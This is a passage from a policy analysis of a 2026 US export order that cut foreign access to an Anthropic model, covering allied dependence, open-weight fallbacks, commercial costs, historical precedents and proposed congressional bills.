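Europe and Asia have bargaining power with Washington because no one can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. They can negotiate through the existing US AI export programme, which offers financing as well as easier licensing.

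Allies have difficulty getting a promise that lasts. The power to cut them off comes from statutes that only Congress can repeal, but a president can withdraw an executive promise overnight. Chavez calls this imbalance "permanent power, temporary restraint". A promise as public as the one to the Emirates is somewhat harder to withdraw, because breaking it would be embarrassing.

It is also unclear what an ally should ask for. RUSI argues that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify a level of access. A testing institute may need a model with its safeguards removed, while a hospital defending its network needs only an account. Without common standards, each laboratory bargains with Washington alone. A company under pressure, as Anthropic was after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, then has little power to keep its promises to Europeans. RUSI contrasts the secret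 threshold in the American review with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when the AI Office may demand access to a model. It proposes shared, published standards, but concedes that standards bodies move more slowly than governments that believe they face a security threat.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They also recommend testing the switch regularly, which is sensible because an untested backup may fail when it is needed.

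The advice to use suppliers from different countries is awkward because its proponents say only the United States and China produce frontier models. A Dutch hospital that followed it fully would have to buy from a Chinese company just as the EU is becoming more wary of Chinese technology. Two American suppliers would have been enough in June, when Anthropic's competitors stayed online, but a rule covering all models above some threshold would cut off access to both. A second contract would also help if a supplier went bankrupt or was taken over. The Surrey paper describes the frontier laboratories as commercially fragile because they borrow and raise money far ahead of their earnings.

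**Open weights at home.** A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. Reiners considers Chinese open-weight models comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. That is too generous for cybersecurity. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

- On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20.
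- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures overstate what an ordinary customer would have got from them. Much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs or reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. But a hospital is still at a disadvantage if its attackers have better models than its defenders do.

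Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. The Surrey paper puts a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. One hospital might hesitate to spend that much, but a national health service could spread the cost. Serving a whole government takes many such installations, so the paper estimates a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing open model to a national language costs only a few million dollars.

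Most of those chips would be American. This creates less dependence than remote access does, because the US government can refuse to sell more chips but cannot easily switch off those already installed. The November chip rule shows that a friendly country can need a licence to buy more.

American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead, so a ministry that insists on American or European weights will probably get a less capable model. A ministry that accepts Chinese weights faces two political risks: Beijing could stop its companies from publishing later versions, and Washington could restrict the models. In July, reports that Washington was considering such limits drew protests from 179 founders and companies, and then from a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national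 security question for the UK* (2026) warns that if allies had to adopt the same limits, Washington would control both their main supply and their fallback. It recommends storing the weights locally, along with enough computers to run them, instead of relying on being able to download them in an emergency.

**Sovereign AI.** Training a frontier model is very expensive. The cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. At those rates, a country that matched the leaders once would have to spend roughly six to twelve times as much to match them again two years later. Projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion per model, excluding data centres.

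The EU plans to build four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI processors each under its InvestAI programme, which has a target of €200 billion. Together they would hold fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000. Europe would import the chips and pay about twice the American price for electricity. About 70% of the national AI projects in the April index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, so a good part of the spending moves countries from one American supplier to another.

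For less money than a frontier model requires, a determined government can build one that would have been impressive recently. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same performance takes about an eighth as much. Open-weight models of similar quality may be free to download, so whether the project is worthwhile depends on how much the government values having made the model itself.

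Woodward and Rogoyski compare the choice to satellite navigation. The United States could once degrade or deny its GPS signal, and Europe, although an ally, built its own system, Galileo. Washington has since ended the deliberate degradation and bought satellites that cannot do it, but Europe has kept Galileo. The comparison is a good guide to how allies feel about a supplier that can cut them off, but a worse one to what they can afford, because a navigation satellite stays useful for years, while a frontier model can be outdated within months.

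### What companies say they use

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking European firms or officials how much they rely on American models. The closest is a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, cited in the July letter from 179 founders and companies. Nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or through American providers. The letter's signatories were campaigning to keep open models available, and the Surrey paper's summary gives neither the number of respondents nor the question. Even if the figure is right, it describes young technology companies and is weak evidence about organisations such as hospitals. The survey also shows that a company can use open weights and still depend on an American provider to run them.

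Other evidence comes from vendors with a commercial interest in the issue. In *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* (Tarre, 2026), Eugene Cheah of Featherless.ai, which helps companies run open models, said the shutdown had shown how fragile access to closed models was and might push more customers toward open ones. John Harms of the software company Quantexa said government IT leaders regularly named uncertainty as a significant concern. Both may be right, but neither named a customer that had switched.

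### Did the changes in American rules cause any of this?

European distrust of the United States had many sources before June. President Trump had imposed unexpected tariffs and demanded that Denmark give up Greenland. Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public bodies off Microsoft, and the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with a French one. Reiners notes that American chip controls under both Biden and Trump had also strengthened support for reducing dependence. €1 billion in EU funding calls and a "frontier AI grand challenge" were already under way in April, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

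Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that the dependence was "something that we have always known, but never really felt". This suggests that the order could have made an existing plan more urgent or easier to fund without being the reason for it. Viola seemed to have this in mind on 24 June. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* that Viola presented European sovereignty as trusted cooperation with the United States but warned that limits on access to models could harden Europe's position.

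The rule changes are more likely to have influenced a decision if it was absent from drafts written before 12 June, or if officials changed it afterwards. The decision should also address the specific risk. Building more data centres would be weak evidence, since it could be a response to almost any worry about American technology, from high prices to surveillance. A rule that hospitals must keep a local copy of a model's weights, or a contract clause requiring notice before a model goes offline, would be stronger evidence because it would respond directly to what happened in June. Minutes or budget papers in which officials gave the order as their reason would be stronger still.

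The timing of Canada's stake in Cohere is consistent with a response to the US rules, but there is little other evidence that it was one. Scott (2026) writes in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* that neither Canada nor the EU explicitly referred to the United States when they announced their new partnership, which came as relations with Washington were worsening more broadly. The only American action their joint statement mentions is the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Those sanctions also cut people off from American technology, so even a decision meant to protect against a US "kill switch" may have been prompted more by Khan's loss of email access than by Fable 5.

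The Cloud and AI Development Act offers a cleaner test of the order's effect, because the Commission published the proposed text on 3 June, nine days before the order. If the Parliament and the member states add protections against losing a foreign model, readers can identify them by comparing the final law with that text. For companies, researchers could compare Anthropic's foreign customers with similar customers of Google, whose models stayed online. If Anthropic's customers bought more backup capacity than Google's after June, the shutdown would be the likely reason. If both groups bought about the same amount, the order might have alarmed them equally, or both might have been planning the purchases since the tariffs.

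## What the changes cost American laboratories

Comparing Anthropic's customers with Google's would also show how much business Anthropic lost because of the June order. Neither company publishes its sales by month and country, so the evidence is limited to Anthropic's quarterly accounts, its stock market listing in November and scattered reports about customers. Critics warned in June that American laboratories could lose foreign sales, investors' money and their technical lead over China. These losses can happen separately, since a laboratory could lose every customer in Europe and still have the best model in the world.

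### Foreign sales

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a summary of the company's listing documents by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion in its profile *Anthropic*. If the foreign share stayed the same, about $11 billion of that came from abroad. No figure for OpenAI's foreign share appears to be public.

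Foreigners account for much more of Claude's use than of its revenue. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use came from outside the United States, but consumers bring in relatively little money: subscriptions of all kinds made up only 21% of revenue in 2026. Still, the one-third figure may understate what an order like June's puts at risk. A sale to an American company may count as American even if its engineers in Munich use the model, and those engineers would still have needed a licence to use Fable 5.

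The order began and ended within the second quarter, and Fable 5 came back on the first day of the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion (144%) |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion (47%) |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter of the shutdown, then rose by a smaller dollar amount in the third quarter. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but even with that added back, the increase was about $800 million smaller than the previous quarter's. Part of the difference could be due to foreign customers who left after June, OpenAI's price cuts, or a shortage of computing power at Anthropic, which spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity.

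A rough calculation suggests the direct loss was small. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 would have earned a tenth of that, and none of its users switched to Anthropic's older models, the eighteen-day shutdown would have cost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The tenth is a guess and may be too high. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Anthropic had planned to include the new models in paid subscriptions for two weeks before charging extra for them. The models were expensive to run, so the shutdown also saved the company money.

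Losing customers' confidence could cost more than losing eighteen days of sales. Axios noted that companies were already wary of long contracts because a competitor might release a better model, and that regulation could now be another reason. Anthropic's accounts give some evidence of whether customers became more cautious. Contracted revenue that the company had not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September, so customers were still signing contracts. But these commitments grew by 28% while quarterly revenue grew by 47%. Some buyers may have become more cautious, or more of them may simply have paid for what they used instead of committing in advance.

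Some foreign companies signed up during the shutdown. On 18 June Anthropic opened an office in Seoul, reached an agreement with South Korea's science ministry on AI safety and cybersecurity, and announced deals with Naver, Samsung SDS, LG CNS and Nexon, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. The parties had probably negotiated most of this before the order. Still, any of them could have postponed the announcement, and South Korea's largest mobile operator had just lost access to Mythos over suspected Chinese ties.

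Customers who leave Anthropic may go to another American company. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, had moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The American industry as a whole loses business only if customers choose a Chinese or European model, or run an open one themselves.

That shift was under way well before June. A December 2025 study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models, found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 1% of the text passing through OpenRouter in some weeks of late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and like to switch, so its figures are weak evidence of what banks or hospitals use.

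Nobody appears to have published figures for Chinese or European models that cover the periods before and after the shutdown. A single weekly ranking offers limited evidence. In the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by volume of text, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Luna was one of the three models that OpenAI had held back at the government's request, so the thirteen-day delay did not stop developers from adopting it within six weeks. OpenRouter cautions that volume does not translate directly into users or spending.

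### Investors

On 1 June, eleven days before the order, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that if the restriction proved more than temporary, it was "not great news for U.S. tech firms". The laboratories and their suppliers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they expected to sell the best models worldwide, and that spending would not make financial sense if Washington withdrew each new model. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted the technology analyst David Linthicum, who expected the dispute to end within 48 hours and another to begin six weeks later.

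The stock market expert Jay Ritter told DW, the German broadcaster, that the standoff would not deter investors because they expected the government to lift the restrictions soon. Bankers at the time thought Anthropic could raise between $30 billion and $60 billion.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The price of $83 a share was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in late May, two weeks before the order. The shares gained 17% on their first day even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

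The order therefore had no visible effect on Anthropic's ability to raise money. Investors might have paid even more without the risk of another order, but Anthropic sold its shares above the expected range, so it was hardly short of capital. Reid could still be right, because the warning was about a lasting restriction and this one lasted eighteen days.

In its prospectus, Anthropic mentions the June restrictions and warns investors that similar government action could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends (Business Standard 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). The company believes new restrictions could last longer or cover other models (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). It also warns in the filing of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’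 over AI safety*).

These warnings are weak evidence of actual harm. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so prospectuses list nearly everything. Anthropic's has about 94 pages of risks, including human extinction. Its more specific warning, that the company "may experience material revenue losses", refers to its dispute with the Pentagon, not to the export order.

Anthropic has lost Pentagon business over that dispute. In June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic also warned in its filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld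 the supply chain label. A foreign bank that asks for more protection in its next contract may be responding to both disputes with Washington, so separating their effects will be difficult.

A longer restriction would do more harm, because laboratories commit to computing power years before they have the customers to pay for it. Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments this autumn, of which nearly $70 billion falls due within a year. Sacra estimates that the company's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. If a third of that still comes from abroad, losing all foreign customers for a year would cost roughly $27 billion. Anthropic could cover this from its cash, but it would probably have to cut its plans for new computers. A smaller laboratory would have much less cash in reserve, and it may not have read the government's secret review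 framework.

### Does delay help Chinese developers?

On 26 June, when Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the exemption a practical interim step but said it did not settle how companies could release new models widely. The longer they lacked a system for doing so, "the more likely it is that China will be able to catch up", Hiru News quoted Koren as saying. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor, argued that the limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Anthropic likewise mentions in its prospectus that competitors in less regulated places could move faster.

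Delay could help Chinese developers. An American laboratory that cannot sell its best model has less money to spend on computing power and learns less from its users. It may also hold back later models for fear of another order, which Linthicum called a "chilling effect" on research. Foreign customers may also try other developers' models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre, told Axios that not knowing whether Washington will shut off future models is "a big advantage to open models", and the best open models are Chinese.

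American companies still had the most capable public models in early December 2026, with the best Chinese open-weight models some months behind. In AISI's simulated network attack, for example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 succeeded less often in July than Mythos Preview had in April.

American laboratories do not seem to be releasing models more slowly either. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5 within twelve weeks, although the June order had cut off its foreign researchers for at least two of those weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6. Both might have moved faster without the restrictions, but any slowdown was too small to see from outside.

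Suppose that Chinese models trail by six months and the government holds every American model for 30 days. Foreign customers would then see a gap of five months. The gap would stay at five months for the next model, because a laboratory can train it while waiting to sell the current one. Delay would narrow the gap further only if it slowed the research itself, for example by reducing the money available for training. Koren's argument is therefore stronger for a stoppage of many months than for the thirteen and eighteen days that OpenAI and Anthropic lost.

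Early release can even help Chinese developers, because distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires access to that other model. Any developer in China who planned to distill Fable 5 also lost eighteen days.

The commercial argument looks stronger than the technical one. For routine work, a customer may not care that a model is six months behind if it is cheap and nobody can switch it off. Sacra gives the example of Cursor, an American company whose coding model Composer 2.5 is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American hosting companies offer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States. But these companies already had good reasons to use open models before June, mainly price and the freedom to adapt them. Moonshot may also earn little when another company runs its model, so it does not necessarily gain the revenue that an American laboratory loses.

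### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has restricted its own leading technology before, treating encryption software as a munition in the early 1990s. American companies could generally export mass-market products only with secret keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape, the leading maker of web browsers, therefore offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad.

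In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days on borrowed computers. Foreign banks now knew that the American product they could buy was weak, and Brokat, a German company, sold them software that added strong encryption to American browsers. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, 22% more than in late 1997, and at least 167 of them used strong algorithms.

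Estimates of what encryption export controls cost varied widely. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, thought the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted they would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Nobody could test that prediction, because in January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a technical review.

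The encryption controls clearly helped foreign specialists find customers, but the United States still dominated software when the controls ended. American companies made the leading browsers and operating systems, perhaps partly because foreign buyers could add a German security product to an American browser. A hospital without access to a frontier model can't make up for it with an add-on. However, a small company could write a good encryption program in the 1990s, and dozens of countries had such companies. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, so customers have far fewer alternative suppliers.

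### Satellites after 1999

Critics of export controls cite satellites most often as a precedent. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built communications satellite on board. Engineers from American companies helped investigate, and Congress concluded that they had given China useful knowledge about missiles. A 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter munitions list, effective March 1999. Exporters then needed the State Department's approval to sell a satellite, or many of its parts, even to a close ally.

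Ryan Zelnio wrote in *The Space Review* in 2006 that American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market fell from about 83% before the change to about 50% afterwards. European companies saw an opportunity, and Alcatel, a French manufacturer, began to sell satellites without controlled American parts. It could launch them cheaply on Chinese rockets and advertise them as free of American restrictions.

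Estimates differ on how much of the fall the rules caused. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for American manufacturers, put the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. But when the Commerce Department and the Air Force surveyed the industry, companies said export controls had lost them about $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That is less than a third of the association's annual figure, even though the companies had reason to overstate their losses.

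The fall from 83% to 50% is not a measure of how many buyers the rules drove away, because other things changed at the same time. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after the law took effect, and manufacturers competed for fewer orders. European satellite makers merged into larger groups, and the euro lost value in its first two years, which made their products cheaper for anyone paying in dollars. Operators around the world also ordered only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could shift market shares considerably. Still, Alcatel's decision to redesign its satellites to avoid American parts is direct evidence that the rules drove some buyers away, because an exchange rate would not explain it.

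Congress let the President relax the satellite rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's controls the following year. By then manufacturers had worked under the stricter rules for fifteen years, long enough for a competitor to design new products and win repeat customers. By contrast, Commerce withdrew the June order after eighteen days. Nobody can build a rival to Fable 5 in that time, but a customer can switch to an existing one, because replacing a model takes weeks or months rather than the years it takes to replace a satellite. American laboratories could therefore lose customers much faster than satellite makers did, and win them back faster.

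Foreign companies built alternatives to American encryption and satellites because they expected the restrictions to continue. If foreign customers expect more government orders like June's, competitors may invest to serve them even while every American model is available. Allied plans for sovereign AI could give those competitors a first market.

### What the lost sales might buy

The government can argue that its reviews help American companies sell their models, because government specialists can test whether a model is safe and a customer such as a hospital cannot. Similarly, foreign patients and regulators often trust American medicines because the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed and approved them.

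The comparison with drug approval holds only if buyers can see the result of the review. A drug company can show its approval to anyone, but OpenAI has no such document for GPT-5.6. Some foreign buyers might also find the NSA's role more worrying than reassuring, because the agency spies on foreign governments. No public figures show that the review has helped or hurt sales.

A stronger argument is that preventing a serious attack is worth some lost sales. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. If the June order cost Anthropic $230 million, reducing the chance of one such attack by 2.3 percentage points would have offset that loss. The true cost was higher because customers also lost their tools, but even a cost of $1 billion would require a reduction of only ten points. Officials can also draw some support from Anthropic's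 prospectus, in which the company concedes that its compliance measures have not always worked and that outsiders have got around its controls (Zhou).

Whether the order reduced the risk depends on what attackers could do without Fable 5. Anthropic found that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the results that had alarmed Amazon. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so a shutdown hurts defenders as well as attackers (Roytburg). If both points are right, the order may have slightly raised the chance of an attack, in which case even $230 million was too much to pay. The government's unpublished analysis might support the opposite conclusion.

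## How controls could be kept and made more predictable

The United States could make its decisions on AI models easier to predict and still keep the power to stop a dangerous one. Lawyers, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed ways to do this, but most would make the government somewhat slower or less secretive, or make the rules easier to evade. A good way to test these proposals is to ask what each would have changed about the June order, which was in force from the 12th to the 30th.

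### Published thresholds and the 0Y521 category

In June, developers could not tell what would make a model too dangerous to export. The think tank FAI complained that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. Mayer Brown suggested that once officials identify the technical features that worry them, BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List.

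BIS uses this category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. The Defense and State departments have to agree, and BIS then describes the item in a published rule. Exporters need a licence to send the item anywhere except Canada. The control lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or gives the item a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and the control took effect on the day of publication.

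A 0Y521 entry for AI models would make a control's scope clear, limit its duration and reveal some of the grounds for it. BIS could still act almost as quickly, but it would give up some secrecy. It could publish the kind of ability it worries about, such as writing working exploits for current browsers without human help, but keep the test itself secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass it.

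To publish a threshold, officials would also have had to address Anthropic's main objection in June, that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. A threshold low enough to cover those results would have covered GPT-5.5, and an American licence requirement would not have kept anyone from getting Kimi K2.7. A higher threshold, based on what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, might have covered only Anthropic's models, and most foreigners would then never have had Fable 5. That would have been stricter than having the model offline for eighteen days, but a Dutch hospital would have known not to build anything on it.

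The Canadian engineer in Detroit would probably have kept access, because of the exception for Canada. But a 0Y521 entry would not settle whether remote use is an export, so a customer could still challenge it on that ground.

### Notice before a control takes effect

If Lutnick had given thirty days' notice, the June order would have taken effect on 12 July. It was withdrawn on 30 June, so no customer would have lost access if the talks had gone as quickly. They would probably have taken longer without a shutdown, because Anthropic had a strong reason to satisfy officials while its best models were offline. Notice would also have given hostile users another month of access.

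A compromise would be to block new accounts at once but let existing business customers keep access for a few weeks if the developer already knows who they are. A hospital, for example, would then have time to move its work to another model. A spy who had opened a business account in advance would also keep access for those weeks, so the government would need to be able to cut off particular customers sooner.

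Notice can also go to the developer alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require the Commerce Secretary to warn a developer and let it fix the problem before issuing an emergency order. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June, so they would probably have used that exception. In that case, foreign customers would have lost access just as suddenly, but Anthropic could have contested that written explanation.

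### Exceptions for allied countries

An exception for allied countries would remove much of a foreign buyer's doubt about what the controls cover, provided BIS wrote it into the military-intelligence section that Lutnick used. It would have been of limited help in June, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign and so could not have identified those from an allied country such as the Netherlands.

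Such an exception therefore depends on developers checking their customers before a crisis. Anthropic could check a hospital with a contract and a known address much more easily than someone who signed up with only an email address. With those checks in place, large organisations in allied countries might have kept access to the model throughout June, but most individual users would still have lost it.

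The main drawback is that a front company in an allied country could more easily evade the controls by claiming the exception. BIS could require buyers to sign a statement about who will use the model, as it already does under its exception for friendly countries. The statement would not stop a determined spy, but prosecutors could use it as evidence, and it would make the customer responsible for checking its own users.

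### Fixed terms and conditions for renewal

Lutnick's June order had no end date. The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how a fixed term could work. An emergency order would begin as a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order and renew that for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new written finding based on current facts.

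Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met them, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. If Anthropic had applied on 12 June, it would have had an answer by 26 June, and a favourable one could have shortened the shutdown by four days. The 45-day limit would have made no difference, because it would not have expired until 27 July.

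A time limit is still useful to a customer deciding whether to buy. For the bank in Lisbon, whose American model brings in €5 million a year, a full 45 days offline would cost about €600,000. The bank can budget for that loss, but it cannot estimate the loss from an order with no end date.

However, officials might treat the maximum as the normal length and let an order run for 45 days when they would otherwise have lifted it after 18. Hostile users could also wait for an order to expire. The July text allows unlimited renewals, which protects the government against this but means a restriction could last for years. The Secretary would at least have to publish the reasons every 90 days, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

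### Court review

Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June order ended before a judge could rule, but faster court review might help in a longer shutdown. Under the July text, a developer would have ten days to ask the Commerce Department for a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence supported it. The developer could then challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days.

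For the first few weeks, though, the bill would give customers less protection than they have now. Legion could plan to ask a judge for an immediate block. The July text would bar courts, with one exception, from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If the June events happened again under that law, they could end before a court could intervene. Only the developer would get a hearing at Commerce, so a Dutch hospital would depend on the developer to contest the order.

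Court review would therefore have the most effect on long restrictions. It need not slow the government down, because under the bill an order stays in force while the case proceeds. Some secrecy is lost because officials have to show their evidence to someone outside the department, but judges can read classified material in private.

The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. That might work against an unpopular order that lasts many months, but both chambers seem very unlikely to act within eighteen days.

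### Testing with allied institutes

British and American government testers jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. If they also tested American models together, British officials would know the grounds for a restriction because their own staff would have seen the results. A joint finding in June that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was minor could have shortened or prevented the shutdown. If the testers had instead found the flaw serious, foreign customers would have stayed offline but would have had a better explanation of why.

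An outside tester would also make the result more credible. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Allied governments would more readily believe that a restriction was about safety if Britain's AISI had reached the same conclusion.

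Joint testing could also speed up reviews if the work were divided sensibly, because British testers would add capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal for mandatory pre-release testing that would let a developer launch its model if the government missed a deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the testers' capacity to finish in time.

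Secrecy makes this difficult, because the NSA is unlikely to show its classified cyber test to every friendly government. It would probably share more with Britain, an old intelligence partner, than with the EU's agencies. Results shared only with Britain would be of little use to a Dutch hospital, so the two institutes would have to publish at least a short conclusion, as they did for Kimi K3.

### The three proposals in Congress

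Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and has since revised it without his formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

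*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that the three bills have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ most in what a developer has to do before release.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release | When the government can stop a model |
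|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No government approval and no binding federal safety standard | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | To meet safety standards set by the government | Before release if it seems unacceptably dangerous, or by emergency order |

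The July text of FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as helping to build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This is much more specific than Lutnick's "national security" concerns. Help counts only if it isn't publicly available, so Anthropic could have made its point about Kimi K2.7 as a legal argument. The government could answer that another passage excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than an AI model.

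The Commerce Secretary would decide after consulting a new under secretary for AI security, but would not need that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. Lutnick could therefore have chosen the adviser he had to consult. The order and its preliminary basis would go to Congress within three days, so some committees would have had an explanation by 15 June. The public would have had to wait longer, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders and the reasons for lifting an order, but not provisional orders.

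The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* supports this restraint, arguing that specialists can keep up with the technology while Commerce steps in only for an imminent catastrophe. A foreign buyer might also like it because most models would reach the market without needing Washington's approval.

The MONITOR Act takes the opposite approach. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Developers would know that they needed permission, and customers would know that a model on sale had received it. But a licensing system is predictable only if the regulator has to answer by a set date. An understaffed regulator may let a dangerous model through if a missed deadline counts as approval, or hold up a safe one for months if it counts as refusal, which would leave foreign customers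 guessing again at what Washington will decide.

The SAFE AI Act would set the most demanding rules, and Commerce could limit how fast a developer's models improve. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process along with "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, allied customers could face sudden orders without the standards that might help predict them.

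Foreign customers are largely missing from the debate. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill mentions international practice as something developers should learn from, but includes no role for allied governments or exception for their citizens. Hashim and colleagues report neither in the other two proposals. The July text would let the Secretary restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", which could mean foreigners.

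None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

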